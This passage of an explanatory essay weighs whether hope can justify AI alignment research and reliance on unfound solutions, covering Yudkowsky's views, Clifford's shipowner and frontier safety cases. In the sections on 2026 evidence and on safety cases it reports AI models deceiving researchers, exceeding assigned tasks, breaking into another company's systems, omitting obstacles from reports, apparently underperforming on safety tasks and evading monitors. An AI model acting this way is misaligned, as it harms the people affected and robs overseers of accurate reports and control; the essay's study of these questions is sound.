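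| Systems built from verified parts | Yes, if a program can judge the property | Yes, for some simple properties | Unknown for advanced AI |
| Disputes about human values | Depends on the standard people choose | Depends on the standard people choose | Agreeing on a standard may take too long |

A researcher should therefore give up hope of a test that works for every possible AI system. She can still hope to design a useful system that does what its developers intend, because none of these results rules that out.

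### What the evidence of 2026 adds

Experiments can't settle whether an aligned design exists, but they can help show how quickly people are making progress. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported some of the most encouraging results, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to run AI agents that worked as researchers. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on small language models and used the scores to choose what to try next. They worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth).

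The researchers measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. For example, raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1 closes 75% of the gap. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

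The agents also did better than 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the best AI method was chosen from about 150 attempts. The result still suggests that part of alignment research could become much faster and cheaper. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150 an hour.

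In another experiment, agents using a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, they had closed 65% of the gap on a set of simulated conversations and tasks, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agents had used the same kind of audit to improve the model as the one that produced the 65% score, so that score may overstate how well the training would work elsewhere.

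The word "well-characterized" in the paper's title is an important restriction. The agents could make progress because people had already identified each failure and found a way to score it. Without both steps, an agent would have nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to open-ended research where success is hard to judge, and they didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

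Good average scores are limited evidence of safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety researchers have to show what a system won't do even under pressure, so if a model passes 99.9% of a test, they should be most interested in the other 0.1%. For example, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed such severe misalignment. It also found that one of the faults involved, biased reasoning, had become less common across its released models over time.

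Less encouragingly, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a *New York Times* report that it hadn't met safety standards.

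The cancellation shows that a leading company couldn't make a new model behave acceptably by its planned release date, and that testing found the problem before the public could use it. It is hardly evidence that no aligned design exists, just as an aeroplane that fails its safety tests isn't evidence that safe aeroplanes are impossible.

OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that the new model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects alignment to get harder and tests to become more misleading as models improve. He may be right, but the scores alone can't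 show this. They do suggest that OpenAI prepared a more capable model for release without making it clearly better aligned.

There is also some evidence that AI may help less with safety research than Chen and colleagues' results suggest. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-6 Astra worked on matched coding tasks. It met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the instructions presented a task as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities work. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says there is no evidence that the model underperformed strategically, and suggests that it may have found the safety tasks suspicious but not wanted to refuse them openly. Whatever the cause, researchers who rely on AI agents to save time may save less than they expect.

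A researcher shouldn't change her mind much because of this evidence. Suppose she gives a 0.2 chance that people can solve alignment in the time available. She might think there was a 90% chance of seeing a failure like GPT-6.1 Astra's by now if they can, and a 99% chance if they can't. The cancellation should then lower her credence only to about 0.19. She might also give results as good as Chen and colleagues' an 80% chance of appearing if people can solve alignment in time, and a 60% chance otherwise, since ten measurable failures could be much easier to fix than the rest. If she treats the two pieces of evidence as independent, her credence should end up at about 0.23. Other people would choose different figures, but to justify a large change of mind they would need a reason to think that one of these events was much more likely in one case than in the other.

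## How do alignment researchers justify work they do not expect to succeed?

Some AI alignment researchers think the chance of solving alignment in time is far below 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best known of them, and much of the debate consists of attempts to explain, improve or replace his reasons for continuing the work.

### Preparing for a miracle

*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* is the transcript of a September 2021 session in which Yudkowsky answered anonymous questions from invited guests. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. Yudkowsky thought that if one group built AGI, another would follow within three months to two years, and that nobody would manage in that time to align a system powerful enough to stop the others. He didn't see how hard work alone could solve this.

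When a guest asked what researchers should do, he first said he didn't know, then said they could hope for a miracle and prepare for it. He meant that some part of his picture of the situation would turn out to be wrong in a helpful way. He couldn't say which part, so he wanted preparations that would be useful in many cases. His main example was a research team whose members trust one another and don't publish their results. Even after a miracle, the team would need time to use it, and if every step were public, a less careful group could build AGI first.

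The chance of a helpful surprise can justify work without confidence in any particular plan. Suppose that chance is 5%, and that a prepared team would have a 40% chance of using the surprise, compared with 10% for an unprepared one. Preparing then adds 0.05 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, to the chance of success. But it is hard to estimate how well a team has prepared for something nobody can describe. Working in secret might even prevent the surprise, if it would have come from an outsider who needed to read the team's results.

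Yudkowsky didn't think that poor odds excuse a poor plan. When a guest asked about making the public afraid of AI research, he replied that this might gain a few months or years, but asked what the delay would be for if everyone still died at the end. The idea reminded him of the argument that something must be done, this is something, and therefore this must be done.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, says in its *2024 Communications Strategy* that it has since put policy, communications and technical governance ahead of technical alignment research. It wants to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, which it expects to be difficult but considers the most viable path. MIRI could therefore justify its work by changing what it worked on, without becoming more hopeful.

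### Dignity and log-odds

On April Fool's Day 2022, Yudkowsky proposed that people worried about AI should aim to help humanity "die with dignity", but Jeffrey Ladish, who replied in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), had heard him say nearly all of it on other days. The proposal is partly about motivation. In a passage Ladish quotes, Yudkowsky says it may be hard to keep fighting when doubling humanity's chances only takes them "from 0% to 0%".

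*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* lists three options for an alignment researcher who doesn't expect to succeed. She could change her psychology so that bad odds don't discourage her, although this seems to be very hard for people. She could change her beliefs and decide that something she can do makes survival likely after all. Or, as Yudkowsky suggests, she could change her goal from ensuring humanity's survival to raising the *log-odds* of it, which she can make progress on even if humanity doesn't survive.

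The second option, which the summary calls "hope", is really wishful belief. Yudkowsky certainly rejects that, since he holds that the purpose of beliefs is to be true and that people who need a good thing to happen should use a plan. Hope as most philosophers understand it doesn't require anyone to raise her estimate of the chance of success, and Martin's account forbids doing so. Yudkowsky can therefore consistently reject wishful belief and still tell his guests to hope for a miracle.

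If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, doubling the odds always adds one unit, called a bit, to the log-odds. The table compares some improvements.

| Change in the chance of survival | Percentage points added | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 5.0001% | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| 51% to 51.0001% | 0.0001 | 0.000006 |
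| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | about 1 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 16.7 | 1 |

The improvement from 5% adds about five times as many bits as the equal improvement from 51%, but in the most important sense, expected lives saved, researchers make the same difference in both cases. If eight billion people would otherwise die, adding 0.0001 percentage points saves 8,000 lives in expectation, whether the starting point is 5% or 51%. In the last two rows, doubling the odds adds one bit in both cases, but it adds about 167 times as much probability when the starting point is 50%.

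A researcher who knows the starting probability and only wants to choose the best way to raise it can safely measure progress in bits, because whatever raises the log-odds most also raises the probability most. But bits can mislead her when she compares alignment with her other goals. Doubling the odds of survival from one in a billion earns as much "dignity" as doubling them from one in a thousand, but it saves only about eight lives in expectation, and she might save more by giving her salary to a good charity.

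Measuring progress in bits of log odds can also mislead a researcher who isn't sure how bad the situation is. Suppose she thinks humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 50% or 0.1%. One project would double the odds if the chance is 0.1%, and another would multiply them by 1.5 if it is 50%. Each would do nothing in the other case. On average, the first project adds 0.5 bits and the second adds about 0.29. But the first raises her overall estimate of the chance of survival by only about 0.05 percentage points, while the second raises it by 5. She should choose the second unless she cares about dignity for its own sake.

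So log-odds may be a good way to keep up morale, but a researcher should go back to probabilities when she chooses what to work on. A commenter on Ladish's post defends the idea of dignity on different grounds. He thinks people can often tell that one plan is more dignified than another even when both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero. This is plausible if their sense of dignity tracks which plans are serious, but nobody in the discussion offers evidence that it does.

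### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepts the aim of raising the log-odds but finds talk of dying demotivating. He prefers the phrase "play to your outs," from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is badly behind will usually lose if she just tries to limit the damage. She should work out which cards could still win her the game (her "outs") and play so that she wins if she draws one. She keeps trying to win until the game is over, even though she knows she will probably lose.

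Ladish says that he shares Yudkowsky's strategy and differs only in mindset. He wants to keep hope as a motive, and says that "hope and long odds aren't mutually exclusive". He had recently spoken to a leading alignment researcher who was less motivated because of hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. Ladish is confident that his own framing works better for him but much less sure that it would work better for most people.

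Several readers objected that a card player can know all her outs (the cards that would let her win), while nobody knows all the ways in which AI might turn out well. The situation may, for example, be less bad than it looks. A researcher who sees only one way to win might do something drastic and ruin other chances that she hadn't noticed. Another reader added that it is much easier to do enormous damage than to solve the problem, so a few such people could outweigh the good done by everyone else. Ladish replied that people inclined to rash plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and that a lack of good plans worried him more. He admitted that he didn't know of any outs himself. His approach sounds a lot like preparing for a miracle, since he was working on things that an out might require.

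The framing also seems to make it easy for people to assume whatever they need to be true. Suppose a researcher assumes that her method will work, that AI companies will adopt it and that no careless competitor will get there first. If each assumption independently has a 30% chance of being true, the situation she is planning for has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. One reader recalls Yudkowsky saying that people can make such an assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea.

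Ladish answers that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so it's legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely. But a researcher can work on one without assuming the others will happen. For example, a researcher who assumed that companies would cooperate would overlook a law that could keep people safe even if they refused.

Another objection is that a card player makes all her own moves, while people in a group may not coordinate theirs. One reader imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected many of them to work at cross-purposes. For example, one might try to win the trust of AI companies while another campaigns against them.

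### Effort without hope

One response to talk of dying with dignity separates three things that usually go together: expecting a plan to work ("epistemic hope"), feeling good about it ("emotional hope") and putting effort into it. In one of its examples, a woman gives her plan less than a 10% chance of success but still feels proud of attempting something so difficult. In another, Carol gives her plan the same odds and feels only frustration and disappointment, yet she works just as hard, perhaps out of habit, to impress her friends, or because she has something to protect.

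People like Carol surely exist, but it is less clear that they have no hope. Carol lacks confidence and good cheer, but she presumably wants her plan to work and thinks it might, so she still hopes on the standard account. On a more demanding account, she may lack hope, like Red in the prison film, though unlike him she keeps working on her plan.

Carol's reasons also differ in what they can justify. Habit explains why she goes to work but doesn't show that the work is worth doing. Having something to protect might show this, if her plan has a good enough chance of protecting it. One reader pointed out that soldiers often fight for their squadmates rather than for victory, and recommended work that does some good in the short term. A researcher who makes today's AI systems more reliable has a reason to continue even if she doubts that her methods will work on more powerful ones.

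*Conviction without self-deception* asks whether honesty about the odds is a handicap. A swimmer who gives herself a 17% chance of winning seems less likely to give the race everything than a rival who is sure of victory. But Anna Salamon reports spending about 20 hours playing difficult games, trying to win while knowing that she probably wouldn't, until her effort no longer depended on how likely she thought she was to win. She thinks this had been hard partly because she took each failure as a blow to her ego. This is only one person's report, but it suggests that people can learn to try hard without deceiving themselves about their odds.

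### Believing and "believing in"

Salamon describes these games in *Believing In* (2024). She once asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". At first she thought they were confused, but she later decided that they were doing something different from predicting and equally useful.

She compares a belief to a bet on an outcome that the belief doesn't affect, and "believing in" something to backing a project on Kickstarter, where projects go ahead if enough people pledge money. Someone who says she believes in her bakery means roughly that she is investing in it and expects further investment to pay off.

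Salamon thinks predicting and "believing in" follow partly different norms. The chance of snow tomorrow doesn't depend on whether snow would be welcome, but people should prefer to believe in good projects over bad ones. A prediction has a probability, while the strength of "believing in" is how much someone has committed, so a baker can be deeply committed to a bakery and not very surprised if it fails. It also often helps to choose a commitment that is easy to keep in mind and to make it public, since other people may join in.

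Other norms apply to both. A baker who counts on 200 customers a day shouldn't plan a counter that can serve only 50. People should also learn from experience, as many former Marxists did after Stalin.

An alignment researcher could believe in her project while predicting that it will probably fail. She still needs evidence, because on Salamon's account she is predicting that it is worthwhile to invest for a while *as though* building the project will have good results. Salamon might, for example, aim to finish a difficult email in three hours, although she expects it to take longer, because the target helps her decide how long to spend on each sentence. Similarly, a researcher might aim at a complete solution because the attempt will show her which parts are hardest.

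### Saying "we will win"

One writer on AI risk says "I believe that we will win", although he also says humanity loses by default. He borrowed the words from an advertisement for the US men's football team at the 2014 World Cup, which the team didn't win. The sentence contradicts his forecast if it is a prediction, but not if it is a statement of what he is committed to.

One reader replied that he has hope but doesn't believe we will win, or even that we are likely to. By hope he means thinking that winning is possible and worth working to make more likely. His work requires no more than that. Saying he has hope is less catchy than saying he believes we will win, but nobody could mistake it for a prediction.

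Salamon's test for telling "believing in" from deception is whether the words would still have their intended effect if listeners could see the reasoning that produced them. "We will win" passes if it encourages people who know that the speaker expects to lose, and not only people who take it as a forecast.

Professing certainty may have a practical use, though. Suppose four friends want to start a band, which is worth the effort only if it has at least a 50% chance of succeeding. Each privately gives it a 70% chance if everyone stays and almost none if anyone leaves. If each has an independent 20% chance of losing heart and leaving, the chance that all four stay is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the band's chance of success is only about 29%. Suppose they then all announce that they are certain to succeed. Leaving would now be embarrassing, and if this cuts each person's chance of leaving to 5%,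 the band's chance of success rises to about 57%, which makes it worth starting.

But it may also mislead people outside the band, who could lend it money because of a certainty that no member feels. It can trap the members too. All four might come to think the band is hopeless but keep quiet because admitting it would look like a betrayal. They could avoid both problems by each promising to stay for a year if the others promise the same. That would make leaving just as embarrassing, and they could truthfully tell a lender that their chance is 57%.

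If alignment researchers falsely claimed to be certain of success, governments and companies might take fewer precautions. Yudkowsky opposes lying to keep people's spirits up, partly because people who want to cooperate need to be able to trust what the others say. Gloomy forecasts can also damage cooperation. In the preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he grants that if people think AI developers can't coordinate, they won't try. He remains pessimistic but specifies that his pessimism is about what will happen once the technology has spread beyond the leading companies, and he adds that some people at those companies would probably rather coordinate.

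### Which of these positions need hope?

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* treats what to believe, what to do, what to pay attention to and what to feel as separate questions. Most of the disagreement here is about the last two. Ladish wants to feel hope because it gets him up in the morning, while Yudkowsky advises people not to set their hearts on survival. In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky says he copes by having "a great distaste for drama" and remembering that it isn't about him. Neither man's strategy depends on feeling hope, which is why Ladish can say that their strategies are the same.

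All of these justifications require success to be possible. This is true even of dying with dignity, because the zeros in "from 0% to 0%" are rounded. If the chance of survival were exactly zero and nothing could change that, no project could raise the log-odds, so none could earn dignity in Yudkowsky's sense. A researcher who wants success and thinks it is possible already meets the minimum conditions for hope, even if she doesn't feel hopeful. If she is working for that success, it is hard to see how she could do without hope in this minimal sense. Only someone with another reason for the work, such as its benefits today, could do without it.

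## Can hope justify relying on a solution that has not been found?

A researcher who never finds a solution loses only her time and the money spent on the work. A company that relies on her by building something that will be safe only if she succeeds could lose far more, and other people could lose too.

### The same odds with more at stake

Suppose, as before, that the researcher thinks there is a 0.2 chance that people can find a solution in time. A year of her work costs 10 and, if the problem is solvable, is expected to gain 100. A company is deciding whether to build a machine that will be worth 1,000 if someone finds the solution in time and will otherwise do damage worth 10,000. The company accepts her estimate and assumes, generously, that people will find the solution if they can.

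| Choice | Solvable in time (0.2) | Not solvable in time (0.8) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend a year looking for a solution | 90 | −10 | 10 |
| Build the machine now | 1,000 | −10,000 | −7,800 |
| Build it only after someone finds a solution | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |

The researcher and the company agree about the odds, but only the researcher should go ahead. The search is worthwhile at any credence above 0.1, while building the machine now is worthwhile only above about 0.91. If the damage would be a million, the company would need a credence of about 0.999, which is more confidence than people have in many of their ordinary beliefs.

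The company does best to wait. The last row leaves out the cost of delay, but that cost would have to reach 8,000 before building now became the better choice.

If the machine's benefit were very large, say 50,000, building it now would have a positive expected value despite an 80% chance of disaster, though waiting would still be better. But this calculation adds everyone's gains and losses together. The people harmed might get none of the benefit, and they could fairly object to the company taking this risk on their behalf.

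### Clifford's shipowner

Clifford opened *The Ethics of Belief* with a case like this. A shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that it is old, wasn't well built and has often needed repairs, and he has considered an expensive refit. But he overcomes his doubts by telling himself that the ship has survived many storms, that Providence will protect families looking for a better life, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. He watches the ship leave without worry, and when it sinks he collects the insurance money.

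Clifford says that the owner is guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner sincerely believed that the ship was sound, but he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. He would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, though nobody would have found him out.

Imagine a shipowner who obeys Clifford's rule about belief. He admits that the ship is probably unsound, but he wants the passengers to arrive and thinks they might. He then sends them off without repairing it. His hope may be reasonable, and he hasn't deceived himself about the odds. But his passengers are in as much danger as if he had believed the ship was sound, and he has arguably treated them worse, because he knew about the danger.

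So avoiding unjustified beliefs isn't enough to make reliance acceptable. Clifford considered the objection that the shipowner's mistake lay in what he did, since even a man certain of his ship could have had it examined first. He agreed that the owner had a duty to investigate regardless of what he believed, but thought a man who was already convinced couldn't do it fairly.

The hopeful owner could keep the ship in dock and pay a shipwright to work on it. He could also tell the passengers what he knows. Some might sail anyway because staying at home would be worse, and it would then be harder to say he had wronged them. A warning would do less for people threatened by a dangerous AI system, since many of them might never have chosen to use it.

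### Does all research on AI risk rest on hope?

Two alignment researchers drew a similar distinction in a 2020 online exchange about a proposal for studying human values. A sceptical reader said that *all* research on AI risk rests on hope, because nobody knows that any of it will lead to an aligned system. By hope, the reader meant that the research was reasonably likely to give people a system they could know to be aligned, not that people would watch how a system behaves, make up a figure for the risk and deploy the system anyway.

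This sense of "hope" is stronger than the standard one. Few people would call a 2% chance reasonably likely, so researchers who expect to fail, like Yudkowsky, wouldn't count as hoping. Most of them do count as hoping in the standard sense, which makes the reader's claim more plausible. In either sense, researchers hope to gain knowledge that a system is aligned, which people would need before deploying it.

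The proposal's author defended the work as a precaution, expecting the easier methods that people were trying first to fail. The author would rather explore an approach that proved unnecessary than need one that nobody had explored. The reader found this reasonable but replied that most researchers could say the same about their projects. To persuade anyone to choose this one, the author had to show that it was likely enough to help.

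They disagreed more about how people could know that a system was aligned. The reader pointed out that we judge our friends by our general understanding of how people work as well as by their behaviour. For an AI system, the reader would want to know what its training rewarded, and to question it early in training, while people could still understand it. The author thought that this would still leave a gap between what people measured and what they wanted, and that the gap would matter if a powerful system pursued the measured goal.

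To test this, the reader asked whether it would be good or bad if one of the author's friends became ten times more intelligent. The author thought it would probably be bad, because people's mistakes do limited damage when people aren't very effective, and someone much more capable with a slightly wrong idea of the good could do a lot more. The reader asked whether the author would then make a friend ten times *less* intelligent, and the author said this did seem safer.

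That answer is hard to accept as general advice about friends, but it raises a difficulty for anyone who plans to rely on an AI system. A system's good behaviour at one level of ability may be poor evidence of how it will behave at the next. If so, a developer with good grounds to trust one model would need new evidence before trusting a more capable one.

### Which mistakes are worse?

Worley (2019) argues in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* that people working on alignment should prefer missed opportunities to unexpected failures. He expects AGI to bring either an existential catastrophe or enormous benefits, with little in between. He thinks rejecting an idea that would have worked (a *false negative*) only delays the benefits, while accepting one that won't work (a *false positive*) can lead people to build unsafe AGI by accident.

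This need not rule out research on long shots. Worley's abstract describes a false positive as *pursuing* a research programme that unexpectedly fails, but his introduction describes it as *believing* that an alignment scheme will work when it won't. Only the mistaken belief leads directly to the catastrophe he fears. Clara's twenty-one failed years wouldn't lead anyone to build a dangerous system, as long as she reported the failure.

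Neglecting a good idea can also do more harm than Worley allows. He treats the loss as small because it only delays safe AGI. But if some company is going to build AGI soon whether or not it is safe, ignoring the one approach that would have worked could lead to catastrophe.

Worley is right, though, that researchers who try more unlikely ideas will tend to accept more bad ones. Suppose a test approves every scheme that works and 2% of those that don't. A scheme that had a 50% chance of working before the test has only about a 2% chance of not working once it passes, but one that started at 5% still has about a 28% chance of not working. To make the second scheme as trustworthy as the first, the test would have to approve only about one in a thousand of the schemes that don't work. A researcher may therefore pursue an unlikely idea in hope, but anyone who relies on the result should demand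 a stricter test than usual.

Worley also suggests that when designers must choose between assumptions nobody can check, they choose the ones that do the least harm if false. In one of his examples, designers assume that there are moral facts, and their AGI treats the Golden Rule as one of them. Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. The AGI could easily satisfy both. But it reasons that Alice wouldn't want others to eat cake, so she can't really want cake for herself, and it reasons the same way about Bob and pie. If there are no moral facts, it has made both of them worse off for no reason. Worley therefore recommends a design that leaves open whether there are moral facts and can adjust as it learns.

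Peirce's whist player assumes whatever must be true for her to win, but she loses only a trick if she is wrong. A designer who could harm other people should instead ask what would happen if an assumption were wrong. But Worley's method only compares assumptions with one another, so the least harmful one may still be too dangerous to rely on.

### Could the effort do more good elsewhere?

Großmann worries that waiting for a solution to alignment, which may never come, will delay measures that people already need. For example, AI makes it easy to submit hundreds of applications or public comments, which could overwhelm offices that expect only as many as people would write themselves. He wants developers and institutions to prepare for such problems together, and those who deploy AI agents to remain identifiable and accountable. He also wants people to examine what else could be done with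 the resources used for particular kinds of technical research.

Großmann doesn't conclude that alignment research is worthless, since much of it shows how models fail. That leaves the question of how much of it to fund. If one team helping public offices cope with AI would achieve more than a fiftieth team working on alignment, it should get the next grant. But not every alignment researcher would be good at reforming public offices, and preparing institutions is uncertain too, since, as Großmann stresses, the effects of AI on a complex society are hard to foresee. People who hope to make institutions resilient should therefore justify their work in the same way, by its chance of success, its value and its cost.

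His warning about delay is stronger, but it applies more to relying on a solution than to researching one. A government that leaves its institutions unprepared because it expects researchers to solve alignment is relying on a solution. The researchers can do their work without asking the government to rely on them, and can tell it not to.

Großmann directs this point partly at MIRI, which he quotes as saying that AI development should stop altogether "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". He objects that this treats alignment as something people can solve once and for all. But MIRI's demand doesn't depend on anyone finding a solution. If nobody does, development stays stopped, and the world gives up whatever benefits more advanced AI would have brought. Großmann is still right that existing systems could keep doing harm during a stop, so people would need his measures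 then too.

### Can alignment research encourage recklessness?

Even a successful alignment researcher might increase the danger if her progress made companies more willing to take risks, an effect economists call moral hazard. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of deploying a powerful system, and the system would have a 20% chance of being safe. The chance of a disaster is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. If the researcher raises the system's chance of being safe to 25%, but her result also raises the company's chance of deploying it to 15%, the chance of a disaster increases to 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%.

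But suppose the company was 90% likely to deploy the system anyway. The chance of a disaster was then 72% before her result. If her result raises the chance of deployment to 95%, the chance of a disaster falls slightly, to about 71%. So the worry is most serious when companies would not otherwise have deployed their systems.

Recent evidence on whether they would hold back is mixed. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. But according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company hopes to train later models from the same base. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*, OpenAI's chief executive says that by "pacing" AI development he does not mean stopping it. The company apparently expects to fix such faults as it goes along. That is less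 reckless than releasing the model and hoping for a fix, because the company can keep a model from the public during training, but it still depends on containing the model until it is fixed.

The type of research also matters. Safety research produced OpenAI's tests for deception, which gave the company a reason *not* to release a model. A partial fix is more likely to encourage risk-taking, especially if its inventor says little about when it fails. A company might cite ongoing research as a reason for confidence, as though Clifford's shipowner had defended the voyage by saying that shipwrights were working on a better hull. The researcher can't always prevent this, but she can publish her estimate that the problem probably can't be solved in time and say plainly that nobody should build anything that depends on her solving it.

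### What must developers show before they proceed?

In other industries, companies that want to use a dangerous technology often have to make a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, whereas Kant put it on whoever wanted to give up. Kant's rule was reasonable for a duty to try, but it would be dangerous for deploying a machine.

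OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already barred the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capability, it also required safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never planned to release the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann cites an investigation by the research organisation METR, which found that agents had recognised that the attack was unintended but continued.

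In August, OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company's aim was to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in September, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any such run at the frontier. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Altman has described the company's practice more confidently, saying that it now writes explicit safety cases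 before runs it expects to increase capability significantly. If the documents fall short of what other industries would accept, developers who continue training on the basis of them are still relying partly on hope.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the planned reviews, in which another employee would write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team would have to respond. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. These rules should make it harder for one optimistic manager to talk himself out of his doubts, as the shipowner did. But all the reviewers with a veto work for the company. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also reports that the guidelines don't cover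 deployment. Mowshowitz isn't sure the plan would be enough, though he thinks it would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out.

By November, OpenAI was saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that during research "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors them and requires a safety review before each new stage. As a model gains wider access, preventing harm depends more on alignment, so the company needs its best evidence of alignment when a failure could reach the public.

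Several layers of protection can make up for each other's weaknesses, but only if they don't fail together. Suppose alignment, containment and monitoring each have a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail in one case in a thousand. But a misaligned model that can escape containment may also be good at hiding from monitors. If monitoring fails half the time when the other two have failed, all three fail in one case in two hundred. Großmann cites evidence that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know they are being watched.

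Companies can also argue for going ahead on the grounds that a competitor will if they don't. Suppose that if the company in the table waits, a careless rival will build the same machine with only a 15% chance of its being safe. Waiting then has an expected result of −8,350, which is worse than the −7,800 from building now. But the company should build only if it is at least 93% sure that the rival would build the machine if it waited, and only if building first would stop the rival. People who make this argument rarely have such good evidence about their competitors.

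Agreements between companies could weaken the argument further. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed threshold. Altman and Brockman think that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They leave open how to enforce the limits. They would measure progress partly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that such scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

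Anthropic has put more emphasis on outside inspection. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants every frontier company to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so they can check its safety practices and assess models during training. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has committed to this. Such evaluators would be like a surveyor whom the shipowner couldn't send away, although someone would still have to decide how much evidence was enough. An earlier version of Anthropic's scaling policy, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, tied required safeguards to capability thresholds, but the company has since rewritten that policy. InfoCom reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

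MIRI sets a much stricter condition than either company, because it wants the alignment problem solved before development resumes. OpenAI comes close to this on fully autonomous self-improvement. Its post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, says that developers should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". For other development, both companies would proceed in steps and look for evidence before each one.

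Going in steps lets developers learn from systems that they can still contain, but the risks accumulate. If a company takes ten steps and is 95% sure that each will be safe, the chance that all ten are safe is only about 60%, assuming the risks are independent. MIRI's rule avoids this risk, but it also prevents people from learning whatever they could learn only by building more capable systems. And if Großmann is right that nobody can solve alignment once and for all, development under MIRI's rule would never resume.
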